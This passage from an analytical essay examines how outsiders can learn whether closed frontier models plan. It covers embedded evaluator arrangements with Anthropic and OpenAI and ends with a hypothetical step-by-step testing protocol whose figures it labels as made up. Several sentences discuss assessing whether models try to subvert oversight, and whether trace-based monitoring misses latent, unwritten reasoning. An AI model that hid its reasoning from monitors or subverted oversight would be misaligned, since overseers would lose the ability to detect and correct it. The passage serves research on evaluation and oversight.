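3. The developers of the strongest models withhold all of these.
4. Results from other models don't reliably carry over.
5. So outsiders can't find out how the strongest models plan, and the question stays open.

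Premise 1 is sound. Premise 2 is a little too strong, since star graphs and a reliable off switch let an outsider get some evidence about process from answers alone. Premise 3 holds for the public but not for every outsider. In early 2026, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave the nonprofit evaluator METR raw traces from their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The conclusion also assumes that disclosure would answer the question, which none of the premises establishes.

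Observing a model's behaviour is enough for practical purposes as long as the rules are written down and somebody checks every plan. Someone who needs a delivery schedule, for example, can run a verifier on it and ignore how the model found it. Behaviour is a less reliable guide to what a model will do on a new kind of task. A model that solves Spanner by picking up every spanner would fail if the agent could carry only three, and a further test would expose this only if the tester thought of that change. How a model plans also matters to people who monitor models for harmful plans. Chen and colleagues warn that oversight based only on traces may miss the mechanisms that drive behaviour, and nobody can tell from a planning test score whether such oversight would miss them.

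Open-weight models can show what is possible, as R1 did when it revised its reasoning without any search code, but they are poor guides to what a particular closed model does. Ma and Rui found that Gemma-3-27B chose its rhymes from information at the line break and that the smaller Gemma-3-12B did not. A result that differs between two sizes of one model family can't be assumed to hold for GPT-6 Astra. Results that appear in every model tested are safer to generalize. The article effect appeared in all 23, so it would be surprising if Astra lacked it.

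The strongest objection to the argument is that researchers with full access to a model's parameters still disagree. Maar and colleagues studied some of the same Qwen-3 models as Hanna and Ameisen and reached a more positive conclusion about couplets.

But access did change what they were arguing about. Anyone can rerun Maar and colleagues' fill-in test with the steering left on, as Hanna and Ameisen did, and see whether the effect disappears. The disagreement about Qwen-3 is therefore about which test to trust and what to call the result. Outsiders can't run such a test on Claude or Astra. The argument is therefore right in a narrower form, that secrecy keeps open whether particular closed models search or plan latently. Secrecy has much less to do with the dispute over whether language models in general can plan, because that dispute is partly about what "plan" means, which more access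 won't settle.

### Assessors inside the companies

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Only this kind of access could, in principle, let an outsider test all four claims on a closed model.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Instead, evaluators are to see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that the six METR staff can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require redactions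 of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

In METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that this evidence had been redacted and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who could see it were uncertain what it meant.

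In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The table follows the terms that OpenAI and the assessors announced. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of these terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight in training, testing or internal use | Six people for four months, two public reports |
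| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December, one public report |

OpenAI's agreements limit what outside assessors can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees say only if the company formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. An attested statement about how a model runs would be much better evidence than the interview remarks outsiders had for o1. *Announcing an Embedded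 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will have access to raw reasoning traces, but the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Critics think both arrangements fall short. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised, and Mowshowitz agrees but praises the choice of assessors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close socially to Anthropic's employees, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has.

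Studying planning isn't part of any outside evaluator's role. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined the evaluators' role as checking safety practices, reporting incidents and helping to assess alignment. Earlier outside testing didn't cover planning either. For GPT-5, OpenAI had other organisations test "long horizon autonomy", which concerns how long a task a model can complete, not how it chooses its steps.

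Some of the work comes near the question. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things to examine, including whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. Answering that partly means finding out how far a model can plan without writing the plan down. Goodfire's researchers have the tools to look for latent planning directly. METR will sample attempts from OpenAI's reinforcement learning run, and would probably notice if many of them were at Blocksworld tasks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss problems that arise earlier in development. This applies to planning too, because only someone who sees the training can say what the model practised.

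The public probably would not learn any of this, because details of the tasks and rewards that taught a model to plan could speed up a competitor's work. The most likely outcome is a published conclusion without its supporting evidence, which would still be better than publishing nothing.

### Testing a claim that a new model plans

Suppose a developer announces a closed model that "plans many steps ahead" and cites a 96% score on Blocksworld. An outsider could test this claim as follows. The results are made up.

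1. **Fix the claim.** The testers ask the developer which of the four claims it is making. Before running anything, they write down which results would count against each one.

2. **Test the plans.** They generate 240 solvable tasks in eight domains, including two invented after the model's release, which makes up in part for not having the training records. Each task appears once with ordinary names and once with random strings. They add 60 unsolvable tasks, switch off tools, and run a verifier and a classical planner. The model solves 192 tasks with ordinary names and 180 with random strings, while the planner solves 170. The model recognises 21 of the unsolvable tasks. It clearly produces valid plans, but it is poor at noticing that no plan exists.

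3. **Turn the reasoning off.** The model now solves 14 of the 240 tasks. Its plans therefore depend on its hidden reasoning, or on something else that the setting disables. The testers also run star graphs, with 100 questions at each depth. With two branches, the model needs at least 72 right answers to meet Xu and colleagues' standard of one chance in 100,000. It manages this at six steps but not at seven. If the service has no off switch, the testers have to leave this step out.

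4. **Edit the traces.** This needs raw traces and the developer's permission to alter them. The testers use 60 Sokoban tasks in which a tempting first push makes the goal unreachable. They delete the model's lookahead before it reaches a conclusion and allow it only to state its choice. It now makes the fatal push in 25 tasks, compared with 3 when they delete the same amount of other text. The written search affects the choice.

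5. **Intervene on the activations.** The developer's staff or an embedded assessor runs the testers' code with the reasoning off, on many variants of Sussman's task. Once all three blocks are on the table, the model has to pick up B so that it can stack B on C. The code removes the representation of that later stacking action. If the model then picks up A instead, and removing unrelated representations has no such effect, it was choosing its action with a later one in view.

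6. **Check for a search around the model.** The developer states in writing how many times the service runs the model for each answer and whether anything selects among the results. An assessor compares this with the code, then runs the model once per task. If single runs solve 188 tasks and the public service solves 192, selection contributes little.

7. **Publish the refusals.** The developer in this example allows the first three steps and declines the rest. The testers can then report that the model produces valid plans for new tasks, and that it rarely does so with reasoning switched off. They can't report that it searches, and they should say which tests the developer turned down.
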